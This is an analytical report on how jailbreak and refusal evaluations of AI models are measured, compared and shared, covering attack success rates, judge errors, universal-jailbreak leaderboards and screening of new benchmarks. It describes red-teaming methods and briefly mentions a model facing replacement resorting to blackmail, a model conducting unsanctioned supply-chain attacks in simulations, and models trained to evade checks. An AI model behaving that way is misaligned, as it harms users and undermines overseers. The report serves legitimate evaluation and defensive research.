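
Most jailbreak studies report an attack success rate, but in Solanke's catalogue this label, like "safety score", covers several different measurements. Some benchmarks count every success, some count each successful strategy only once, some grade the severity of the answer, and some measure how much a defence reduces the model's vulnerability.

In an invented example, a tester has 100 harmful requests and ten jailbreak strategies, and tries each strategy on ten of the requests. The model answers 30 requests: 27 with strategies A, B and C, three with strategy D, and none with the other six. An expert finds 18 answers useless, eight partly useful and four fully useful, including all three from strategy D. The severity score gives each useless answer 0 points, each partly useful answer 0.5 and each fully useful answer 1.

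The developer then blocks strategies A, B and C, and the tester repeats the study.

| Counting rule | Before the repair | After the repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered, out of 100 | 30% | 3% | 90% |
| Strategies that worked at least once, out of 10 | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Severity points, out of 100 | 8% | 3% | 63% |

All three rates before the repair come from the same 100 answers. A developer with a limit of 10% would have passed the model under the severity rule and failed it under the other two. The repair looks most impressive under the first rule, although it left three of the four most dangerous answers in place. Nobody could convert one rate into another without the record of each attempt.

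### How many attempts count as one

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate usually isn't the share of attacks that succeed. It is the share of harmful requests for which the tester eventually got an answer, so a tester can raise it by trying more often. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

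If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 392. An earlier paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it allowed its own method 392 responses per request and the rival only one. The difference may be due more to the number of responses than to the methods.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that repeating requests greatly increased the success rate. When Llama 2 answered each of their 50 unaltered requests once, no answer counted as a success. When it answered each request 100 times, at least one answer counted as a success for half of the requests under one judge and for all of them under another. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, and a new jailbreak should have to do better than plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues got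 a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 with 50 responses to each unaltered request, while the best of 17 published methods had scored 88% in another study. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges.

The formula makes two studies comparable only if every request is equally hard. Suppose a study publishes an average success rate of 10% for one attempt. If every request has that rate, ten attempts will produce at least one success on 65% of requests. If half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 20% of the time on each attempt, the figure is 45%.

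Evaluators also have to choose whether to report a model's average or its worst answer. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, in several rewordings and in a simulated work setting. Counting only the worst answer to each item lowered safety scores by 14 to 37 points. Some of that drop may come from changes to the questions, since a human rater judged that only 83% of a sample of rewritten items kept the original harm. Still, two teams with the same answers could publish very different scores if one reported the average and the other the worst.

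### Who decides what succeeded

The judge, the person or program that labels each answer, can affect a jailbreak's measured success rate more than the attack does. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods on three models and scored the results with three judges. The first judge counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that followed written criteria for refusal, detail and persuasiveness. One method succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under the first judge, 94 (62.7%) under the second and 4 (2.7%) under the third. It ranked first of the eight methods under two judges and last under the third.

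A check of 50 answers from one model partly explains this. In 31 of them, the model only restated the request. Those answers contained no refusal phrase but gave an attacker nothing useful.

No judge was consistently stricter than the others. The classifier recorded no successes for another method, while the language model recorded 56 out of 150. Nobody can tell which judge was right without a set of answers that people have labelled carefully. The three target models were also small and old, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim the differences are statistically significant.

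Even a good judge can distort a comparison if it makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula:

expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, the reported success rate is 60%. If it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second, the reported rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

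The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" requests about political activity from an earlier study and found that answering them would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed, so a high jailbreak success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

### What was running that day

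Jailbreak results go out of date when a developer changes the model or its filters, and the developer may keep the product's name. On FORTRESS, a public comparison of safeguards by Scale AI, two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated about ten weeks apart scored 54.9 and 61.7 (lower is better), so someone who looked up "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could find either figure.

The test can change as well. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security vendor's monthly ranking, one Qwen3.5 model's score fell from 92.37 to 77.58 between editions. The model's publicly available weights don't change on their own, so the most likely cause is a harder or different test, not a decline in the model's safety.

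### Comparisons across developers

These problems are smaller when one team tests several developers' models under the same conditions. Developers rarely do this. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, they usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its own predecessor.

In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues) compared the safeguards of four companies' leading models. The researchers assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from publicly known components, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

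Timm and colleagues tested jailbreaks in three stages because running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much. A jailbreak first had to work on at least half of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 new ones. They then tested it on all 72 and called it universal if it worked on at least 75%. The new requests in the second stage act as a small replication. If requests are independent, a jailbreak that works 30% of the time has a 19% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but only a 3% chance of then passing the second.

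| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-chosen ones | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. The expert's jailbreaks worked far more often than the random ones, but mostly on the same models and in the same areas. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five areas, the success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93. A team that only wants to know where a model is weak could probably do without the expert.

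The gap between the models is much too large to come from scoring errors, but the smaller differences need more care. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. So many jailbreaks passed on Grok 4.5 that the misses can't be spread evenly, but the counts are probably still too low. The judge was worst in biology, where it missed a third of the successes. The expert's set had produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3, while Grok 4.5 had none. This looks like a real improvement, though some jailbreaks may still work there and fall just short of the 75% bar. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse.

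The zero results for Claude and GPT have limits too. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. Since the components allow more than 100 million combinations, several hundred thousand could work without the study finding one. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which they say can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards.

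This helps reconcile their result with that of AISI, which had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its trends report. AISI's testers are experts who can keep working on one system. They needed about 40 times as long to find a biological jailbreak in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection still varies between companies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that developers have made progress but attackers succeed at a high rate.

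If every system eventually fails, another study that only checks whether a jailbreak exists adds very little information. The time or money needed to find one is more informative, provided that the testers have similar skill.

Large contests are another way to test many systems at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites one in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 systems. In a contest, developers don't each have to recruit their own attackers, and the same pool of participants attacks all the systems. But the 60,000 figure counts only successes, so readers can't calculate a success rate without knowing the number of attempts. It may also represent far fewer separate weaknesses, because participants have good reason to reuse a strategy that works.

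A broad survey can produce much worse results because of how it counts failures. Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests to 134 models, and only two provisionally passed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Eighty-one models gave a complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. If one useful answer is enough to fail, a model that gives one only 0.5% of the time still has a 96% chance of failing somewhere in 627 requests. FAR.AI's rule is far more lenient, because a model does badly only when a single jailbreak works on most requests in an area, so the same model could fail Tech Against Terrorism's test and do well on FAR.AI's.

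### Before and after safeguards

A test before safeguards measures what a model could do for someone who got past them all. A test after safeguards measures how hard it is to get past them. Neither can replace the other, and Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report both. They distinguish four cases:

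| Before safeguards | After safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Model refuses | Low risk, even if someone defeats the safeguards |
| No dangerous ability found | Model helps | Release may be safe, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability | Model refuses | A hosted service may be safe, but the developer must keep the weights secure |
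| Dangerous ability | Model helps | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from a chemistry test harmless enough for the models to answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 70–75% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, yet both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous requests. Based on refusals alone, the two models would seem about equally safe, although a successful jailbreak of o1 would give an attacker more. GPT-4o had roughly the same knowledge as o1 and complied half the time.

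These models are old, but the distinction still affects how to read current results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with the cyber safeguards switched off, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) warns that the results don't reflect public use. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers for those simulations because they might have blocked the behaviour it wanted to observe. A team that ran the same simulations on the public version would be measuring something different, so a lower rate of attacks would not contradict AISI's results.

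In FAR.AI's comparison, Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so their figures measure how often safeguards fail but not how much an attacker would gain.

### When to repeat a jailbreak study

Repeating a jailbreak study is most useful after something has changed, especially if the developer has added new safeguards. Rerunning the old jailbreaks shows whether known weaknesses have been fixed, but the tester also needs some new ones to learn whether the safeguards work more generally, because the developer may have trained the model or its filters on the old ones.

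A new class of model also justifies a repeat. Timm and colleagues tested models as chatbots, so a study of the same models as agents with tools would fill a gap. A study of downloadable models would too, since people can run them without the filters that protect a hosted service.

Outsiders have good reason to check when a developer claims to have fixed a weakness. thezvi, for example, describes the decline in the GPT-6.2 models' jailbreak resistance as only partly mitigated. The check needs enough attempts to detect a jailbreak that rarely works. If a jailbreak fails in all n independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n. Thirty straight failures therefore rule out only rates above about 10%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. The tester should also send some harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would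 otherwise pass.

If the first team saved the model's answers, another team that doubts the judge can score them again without sending the model any new requests. This is much cheaper than repeating the whole study, and it tests the judge more fairly because both sets of scores come from the same answers.

Repeating a study adds little when nobody has tried to fix the weakness it found. Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 models with their safeguards removed, and all 13 failed, so a fourteenth would almost certainly fail too. Recording that a known weakness remains has some value, especially if the developer has promised to fix it, but rerunning a few of the original inputs is enough. A new set of requests and a new judge would add work and make the result harder to compare with the first.

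Testers can reduce the need for repeat studies by keeping the model's response to every attempt, along with the date, the model version and the safeguards in force. Chouldechova and colleagues also want testers to report the judge's error rates separately for each model and jailbreak method. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* suggests publishing success rates by family of strategy with every release. A second team could then see which families the first had covered and test the others, without either team having to publish a working jailbreak.

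## Screening a proposed evaluation before it is built

The best time to look for overlap with existing tests is before anyone writes the items for a new one. A funder, institute or evaluation team can do this in six steps. The costs below are rough estimates for a benchmark with a budget of a few hundred thousand dollars.

| Step | Evidence that settles it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decision | A named person states which result would lead to which action | A day of staff time |
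| Search for existing tests | A test with similar items and grading that still runs | Two to five days |
| Ask developers privately | Dates, model versions, sample items and a result | A few hours, then two to four weeks of waiting |
| Pilot a small version | Scores on models that already have public results on similar tests | $10,000 to $20,000, mostly for writing and checking items |
| Compare it with existing tests | A correlation precise enough to act on, and a list of failures that the old tests miss | Two or three days of analysis |
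| Build, adapt, merge or drop | A written reason | One meeting |

Suppose applicants ask a foundation for $250,000 to build a refusal benchmark of 600 harmful requests, each placed inside an ordinary office task such as summarising a chain of emails. They argue that the harmful requests in existing tests are too obvious.

### Before the pilot

The foundation first asks who would use the results. A government agency is choosing between three models for its staff, and it will exclude any model that helps with more than 5% of such requests. If the agency had planned to buy the cheapest model regardless of the results, the foundation could have rejected the proposal after one phone call.

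Naming the decision can also rule out parts of a test. Gekker and colleagues give the example of an official who worries about software developers attacking the infrastructure where they work. Those attackers already know their target, so the official doesn't need to test whether a model can research one from outside. Ngo adds that a test should be informative well above and below its threshold, because one built around a single pass mark is useful only while models are close to it. The agency should therefore ask for the share of requests each model helps with, as well as whether it passes.

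Someone other than the applicants should search for existing tests. In medicine, *Barriers and Facilitating Factors for Conducting Systematic Evidence Assessments* notes that researchers who search informally tend to cite studies that support their own plans. Solanke's catalogue is a good place to start because it has a separate sheet on how each benchmark calculates its scores, which helps the searcher reject tests that match the proposal in name only. It also lists languages, and 165 of its 195 benchmarks are in English only, so a proposal for a Swahili refusal test would be less likely to duplicate an existing one.

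In the invented case, the search finds HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two public refusal tests that cover similar harms. It also finds an abandoned benchmark with 150 requests embedded in office tasks, whose code no longer runs. Developers mention private refusal tests in their system cards but don't describe the items.

The foundation then writes to four developers. It asks whether they test refusal inside office tasks, on which models, when they last did, and whether they would show a few sample items to a neutral reader. They could answer without revealing the test, but the poor response to the AI Agent Index suggests that several won't reply. One developer says it has 300 such items but sends no samples or results. The agency can't use that answer, so the foundation carries on. It has lost no time, because the pilot began while it was waiting.

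For the pilot, the applicants write 60 requests and run them on 12 models that Desai and colleagues tested. Desai's team released the models' scores on individual items from 56 benchmarks, so the applicants can compare their results with those benchmarks without rerunning them. They should use the original settings, such as giving no worked examples, and check that the same model versions are still available.

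The computing time is short. Desai's study took about 1,050 hours on H200 chips to run 53 models on 56 benchmarks, an average of 0.35 hours per model per benchmark. Running twelve models on one benchmark would therefore take roughly four hours, and any closed models would also incur fees.

### What a pilot on 12 models can show

Across the 12 models, the pilot has a rank correlation of 0.80 with SORRY-Bench. This looks like duplication, but 12 models are too few to establish it. To get a 95% confidence interval for a correlation r across n models, an analyst first converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

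z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The interval on that scale is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3). For r = 0.80, z is 1.10, and with 12 models the margin is 0.65. Converting both ends back gives an interval from 0.42 to 0.94. (For rank correlations it is slightly wider, from about 0.40.)

At a correlation of 0.94, the two tests would share 88% of their variance and the new one would be nearly a copy, while at 0.42 they would share 18%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench across 134 models. The pilot is consistent with that much overlap or far less.

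More models narrow the interval:

| Models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 53 (all of Desai's) | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| 169 (those with responses on all eight of Fonseca Rivera's benchmarks) | 0.74 to 0.85 |

The applicants should choose their comparisons before seeing any scores. If they compared 12 models' results with 40 independent, unrelated tests, the highest correlation would typically be around 0.6 by chance.

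They should also grade the pilot the same way as the test they compare it with. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sorted eight safety benchmarks into three groups by how models performed on them. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell into the same group as a health benchmark instead of joining HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. This may be partly because AdvBench and the health benchmark were the only two that used simple text matching to score answers.

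To narrow the interval, the applicants run the 60 requests on all 53 models. The correlation with SORRY-Bench is again 0.80, which rules out the possibility that the new test measures mostly something different. But the correlation is 0.90 for the 40 requests in which a single document states the harmful aim, and only 0.40 for the 20 in which the aim becomes clear when the model combines two documents. Scores based on 20 items are noisy, which could explain the low figure, so the applicants write 40 more requests of this kind. The correlation stays at 0.40, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.60.

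The foundation's best choice is to adapt the abandoned benchmark. Repairing it and adding 200 two-document requests costs $90,000, so with $20,000 for screening, the foundation spends $110,000 instead of $250,000. Dropping the proposal would make sense if an existing test measured the same property and the agency could get the results. Merging would make sense if another team were building much the same thing.

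Screening that costs $20,000 and might save $160,000 pays for itself if the chance of that saving is above one in eight. For a $30,000 project, the same screening would need a chance of at least two in three. A small project therefore needs only the search and a few emails, and a cheap run of an existing benchmark needs no screening.

### Shortened tests

Sometimes a short version of an existing test can answer the question. Two studies from 2026 used item response theory, the method from educational testing that Desai and colleagues also applied, to find out how few items would reproduce a benchmark's results. Both used this version:

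P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

As before, θ is the model's level of the trait and b is the item's difficulty. The new term, a, measures how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. An item's information about a model is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. An item the model passes 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as an equally sharp item it passes half the time.

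In an adaptive test, software gives the model the most informative item, updates the estimate of θ after the response, and chooses the next item. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried this on six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They looked for how many items were needed for the ranking of ten held-out models to correlate at 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

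| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with the same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTest | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

The savings are large on five of the six benchmarks, but selecting items doesn't always beat choosing them at random. Random items did just as well on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items reached 0.90, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 after 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend these methods for expensive tests that people run repeatedly, because estimating a and b first requires collecting responses from many models.

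Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, used up to 192 models to test whether a few adaptively chosen items could replace a full benchmark. About ten items reproduced the model rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the over-refusal test OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, which would cut the cost of running those tests by 97–99%. These items predicted full scores with 18–34% less error than ten random items did, but with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

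These two studies themselves overlap, since both shortened HarmBench and both had support from the same mentoring programme. The second was still worth doing because it covered more models and found an advantage for selected items on HarmBench that the first had not found.

Like Ndzomga's shortened agent tests, these short tests are much better at ranking models than at estimating their scores. Fonseca Rivera's fixed 25-item test of refusal ranked held-out models well, with a correlation of 0.94, but its typical error was 4.7 percentage points. A model that helps with 8% of harmful requests could therefore easily appear to help with 3% and pass the agency's 5% limit.

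Both studies also discard items on which nearly all models behave alike. That includes any harmful request that every model answers, even though a developer would want to know about such a request. Neither study covers long agent tasks, where shortening a test would save the most money.

### What medicine has tried

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. They use systematic reviews, which search for every study of a question by a stated method, and meta-analyses, which pool the results. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the pooling after each new trial, so it can show when the answer became clear.

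One well-known case is aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. In 2005, Dean Fergusson and colleagues published an analysis of 64 trials. *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses* (Rosén, 2009) cites an editorial in *The Lancet* that concluded from the pooled results that the effect had been clear since the twelfth trial, in 1992. Researchers kept running trials for another decade, and few of them seem to have known the earlier work. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, new reports cited at most 33% of the relevant earlier ones, a share that later fell to 10%, and none cited the existing systematic reviews.

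Rosén thinks the later trials of the drug were probably unnecessary for measuring blood loss but not for measuring deaths. He checked 52 studies that a 2007 review had pooled to compare death rates. None of the randomised trials was large enough to detect a difference, and only seven were designed to study mortality.

Fergusson also helped lead BART, a larger trial that compared aprotinin with two other drugs. Within 30 days, 6.0% of the aprotinin patients had died, against 3.9% and 4.0% in the other groups, according to *A Comparison of Aprotinin and Lysine Analogues in High-Risk Cardiac Surgery*. The trial stopped early, and aprotinin left the worldwide market in October 2007, as Hébert, Fergusson and colleagues (2014) recount in *Regulatory decisions pertaining to aprotinin may be putting patients at risk*. Researchers still disagree about whether withdrawing the drug was right, according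 to *Intraoperative Hemostatic Agents in Thoracic Aortic Surgery*.

If a funder had asked only whether trials of aprotinin already existed, it would have rejected BART. Asking about bleeding and deaths separately could have led it to reject many small trials but still approve BART. A coauthor of the 2007 review, replying to Rosén, also pointed out that BART's planners had relied heavily on earlier meta-analyses, so checking the existing evidence can improve a new study as well as prevent one.

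Proposals to make researchers do this check go back to at least 1993, but *Redundant trials can be prevented* records doubts that anyone could enforce it. Funders seem to have enforced it better than journals. The UK's National Institute for Health Research requires applicants to justify a new trial with existing evidence, and its trials programme runs its own updated search before deciding whether to fund the trial. *Using systematic reviews to inform NIHR HTA trial planning and design* (Bhurke, Cook and colleagues, 2015) found that 42 of the 47 trials the programme funded in 2006–08 had used a systematic review, as had all 34 funded in 2013. The other five had acceptable reasons for not using one. In one case, the existing reviews didn't cover older patients.

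Bhurke and colleagues worked for the institute they were studying, and citing a review doesn't prove that it influenced the trial. Still, the rates are much higher than elsewhere. *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent* combined surveys from 12 medical fields and found that researchers used a review to justify fewer than half of new studies.

Journals have had less effect. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined 4,003 trials that each had at least one earlier review to cite. The share that cited one rose from 35.5% in 2007–08 to 71.8% from 2020, but trials in journals that required a citation were no more likely to include one after adjusting for other differences. Jia and colleagues suspect that journals don't enforce the rule. Even if they did, the money has already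 been spent by the time a paper reaches a journal.

Trial registries can help people find studies that are still under way, years before a journal search would. BART's entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Blood conservation using antifibrinolytics in cardiac surgery*, lists the condition, drugs, doses, planned end of recruitment and an ethics approval from September 2002. The results appeared in 2008.

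### What carries over to AI

The procedure is also well suited to AI evaluations. An AI funder can define the question narrowly, run its own search for existing evaluations and refuse funding before any money is spent. A public entry for a planned evaluation could name the property being tested, the model and the tester without revealing any test items.

The idea that evidence can settle a question for good is harder to carry over to AI models, because even twelve tests of one model are weak evidence about its successor. Twelve trials of aprotinin could answer the question for later patients because the drug's effect on bleeding did not change between 1992 and 2002. A screener can establish that two tests measure much the same thing, but even that may change as models change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the items they selected may not stay informative for future models.

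A screener also needs to know whether an old result still applies to the model now on sale, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues offer a way to check with relatively few questions. A 40-item test could tell apart 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. For closely matched models, they compared individual answers to 500 items and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Rerunning part of an old test could therefore show whether its result is out of date, but might not work on a model trained to evade the check.

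Redundant medical trials also do more harm than redundant AI evaluations. *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials* found 983 trials of standard heart-attack treatments in mainland China and classed 775 as redundant, because they were still recruiting a year after guidelines had made the treatment routine. Patients in the control groups went without the treatment. A redundant AI evaluation mostly wastes money and skilled staff time, so an AI funder can approve some proposals that are as doubtful as trials a medical ethics committee should reject.

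### How screening fails

A screener who looks only for novelty will reject useful replications. *Accumulating Research*, which collects cumulative meta-analyses, reports that later studies sometimes challenged an unfavourable early result, though this was fairly rare. Applicants should be able to declare a replication and skip the comparison with existing tests. The funder would then ask how much depends on the earlier result and what kind of error the replication could expose.

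Screening also favours established groups, which know whom to contact at a developer and can pay for a pilot themselves. There is a similar pattern in medicine, where Jia's study found that 60.3% of trials with at least 100 participants cited a review, compared with 51.6% of smaller ones. Authors in high-income countries also cited reviews more often than others. The funder can reduce the advantage of established groups by doing the search, writing to developers and paying for the pilot. Owners of an existing benchmark have an interest in calling a new one redundant, so they can give evidence but shouldn't make the decision.

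Developers' own accounts are another weak point, because a company that doesn't want an outside test can claim it already runs its own. The aprotinin reviewers had a comparable problem with the largest of their 52 studies, which had 1,784 patients. Its published report described random assignment, and they accepted this in good faith. The study's senior author later checked his files and told them that it didn't meet modern standards for a randomised trial. Excluding the study didn't change the review's conclusion, but a funder who relies on a developer's false claim may make the wrong decision. The funder should count a private evaluation only if the developer gives the decision-maker, or a neutral reader, the model version, date, sample items and result.

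A month of screening is too long when a model is about to be released or an incident has just exposed a new danger. The funder can set a limit of ten working days, after which the team may go ahead even if developers haven't replied. For urgent tests, it can screen afterwards, before anyone pays to expand or repeat them. It should list in advance what counts as urgent, so that applicants can't postpone screening just by calling their tests urgent.

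Even with these safeguards, a funder will reject some good proposals and never find out, because those tests are never run. Each year, it could pay for pilots of a few rejected proposals chosen at random. If those pilots often find failures that existing tests miss, the screening is too strict.

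## Sharing tests and results between developers

Funders can use screening to avoid paying for near-copies of existing evaluations, but much of the expensive duplication happens inside companies that no funder screens. Developers can reduce it by sharing tests, results, known weaknesses or access to their models. The table lists these arrangements, starting with the one that reveals the least.

| What developers share | Who sees it | Work it can save |
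|---|---|---|
| Code for public tests | Anyone | Writing and debugging a harness |
| Scores and settings in a common format | Anyone | Running a test whose result already exists |
| Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members of a closed group | Finding the same weakness again |
| Access to a model with some safeguards relaxed | One other developer, then readers of its report | Building a test that the other developer already has |

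### Shared test code

Two teams that want to run the same public test often write separate software for it. Inspect Evals, a free library of ready-made evaluations, saves them that work. AISI created it in 2024 with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and opened it to outside researchers (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*). After installing the library, a user can start most tests with one command.

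The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* catalogue includes the 3,668 questions of WMDP, the bias test BBQ and a set of 40 real flaws in web applications. It also includes ten Google DeepMind tasks that test whether a model could spread and sustain itself, and a scenario in which a model facing replacement may resort to blackmail. Building the blackmail scenario from scratch would take far more work than running it.

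The library doesn't reduce the number of runs and may well increase it, because each run takes less work. Teams that use the same code avoid differences between harnesses, but they should check how much of a test the library contains. Its version of one situational awareness benchmark has five of the 16 tasks, so a score from it isn't comparable with a score on the full set.

Shared test code also needs maintenance. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, by Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, describes the first eight months of this work, by the end of which the library had more than 70 evaluations. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the library and accepts code only from approved contributors, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Other people can add their tests to a register that links to their own code. The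 register gives a screener another place to search, but each owner must maintain their own test, so some may fall out of date, like the abandoned repositories that Solanke counted.

Copyright claims can also make a shared test unavailable. According to the library's catalogue, a well-known set of 12,500 competition maths problems went offline after a legal complaint from a publisher.

It is harder to tell how much developers use the library. Some have reported scores on BBQ or WMDP, but they may have run those tests with their own software.

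### A common format for results

A team that needs only a score could reuse an existing one if it knew how it was produced. Every Eval Ever is a public database that stores each run as a file in a fixed format. The contributor records who ran the test, whether they developed the model, how they accessed it, which settings they used and what the score means. A second, optional file holds the model's answer to every item. Batzner and colleagues wrote software that converts the output of three common evaluation harnesses, including the one behind Inspect Evals, so contributing a result takes little extra work.

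In June 2026, the database had results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research, which helps run the project, estimates that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000, or roughly $1.60 for each of the approximately 230,000 results. The estimate leaves out AI agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost much more. Reusing one PaperBench result would save about $9,500, as much as reusing nearly 6,000 average results. The project would therefore save the most money by collecting results for agents, and it already has some.

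Every Eval Ever makes duplicates easier to see but doesn't remove them. Each run gets its own identifier, and conflicting scores for the same model both stay in the database. Contributors often don't know all the settings, so Batzner and colleagues chose not to define when two runs count as the same and left that decision to analysts.

Saved answers also make a replication more informative. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared their results with the published records, one answer at a time. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same procedure but used different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the published record contained empty answers from one model, all scored as zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. Comparing only average scores would have shown that the results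 differed, but not why.

The database's main weakness for safety tests is that developers choose whether to contribute, so a developer's private refusal test appears only if the developer submits it. Five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems, but this shows only that people test those companies' models often.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share with one another information that is too dangerous for a public database. At the time of a May 2026 brief, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI.

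Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously

None of the three categories is specifically for evaluation results. A result showing that a model can help someone make a weapon would presumably count as information about a capability of concern, but a result showing that it can't is harder to fit into any of the three, and a bias score would almost certainly fall outside them. This matters because reassuring results can also prevent duplication. For example, a developer about to spend $2 million on a laboratory trial would like to know that a rival has just run a similar trial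 and found no effect.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive, including informing their own benchmarks and red-teaming. If Anthropic shares a jailbreak, for example, OpenAI can add it to its tests without discovering it independently. This could save a lot of money for the strongest models, for which Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost more than $14,000. OpenAI would still have to run the jailbreak on its own models, because one that works on Claude may fail on GPT.

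According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum has also used it to develop evaluation datasets for dual-use questions in biology and cybersecurity. This is the clearest sign that the agreement could prevent several companies from building the same test. But the only evidence that the agreement works comes from the forum, which runs it. The report doesn't give figures for how much members shared or identify a test that anyone avoided building or running.

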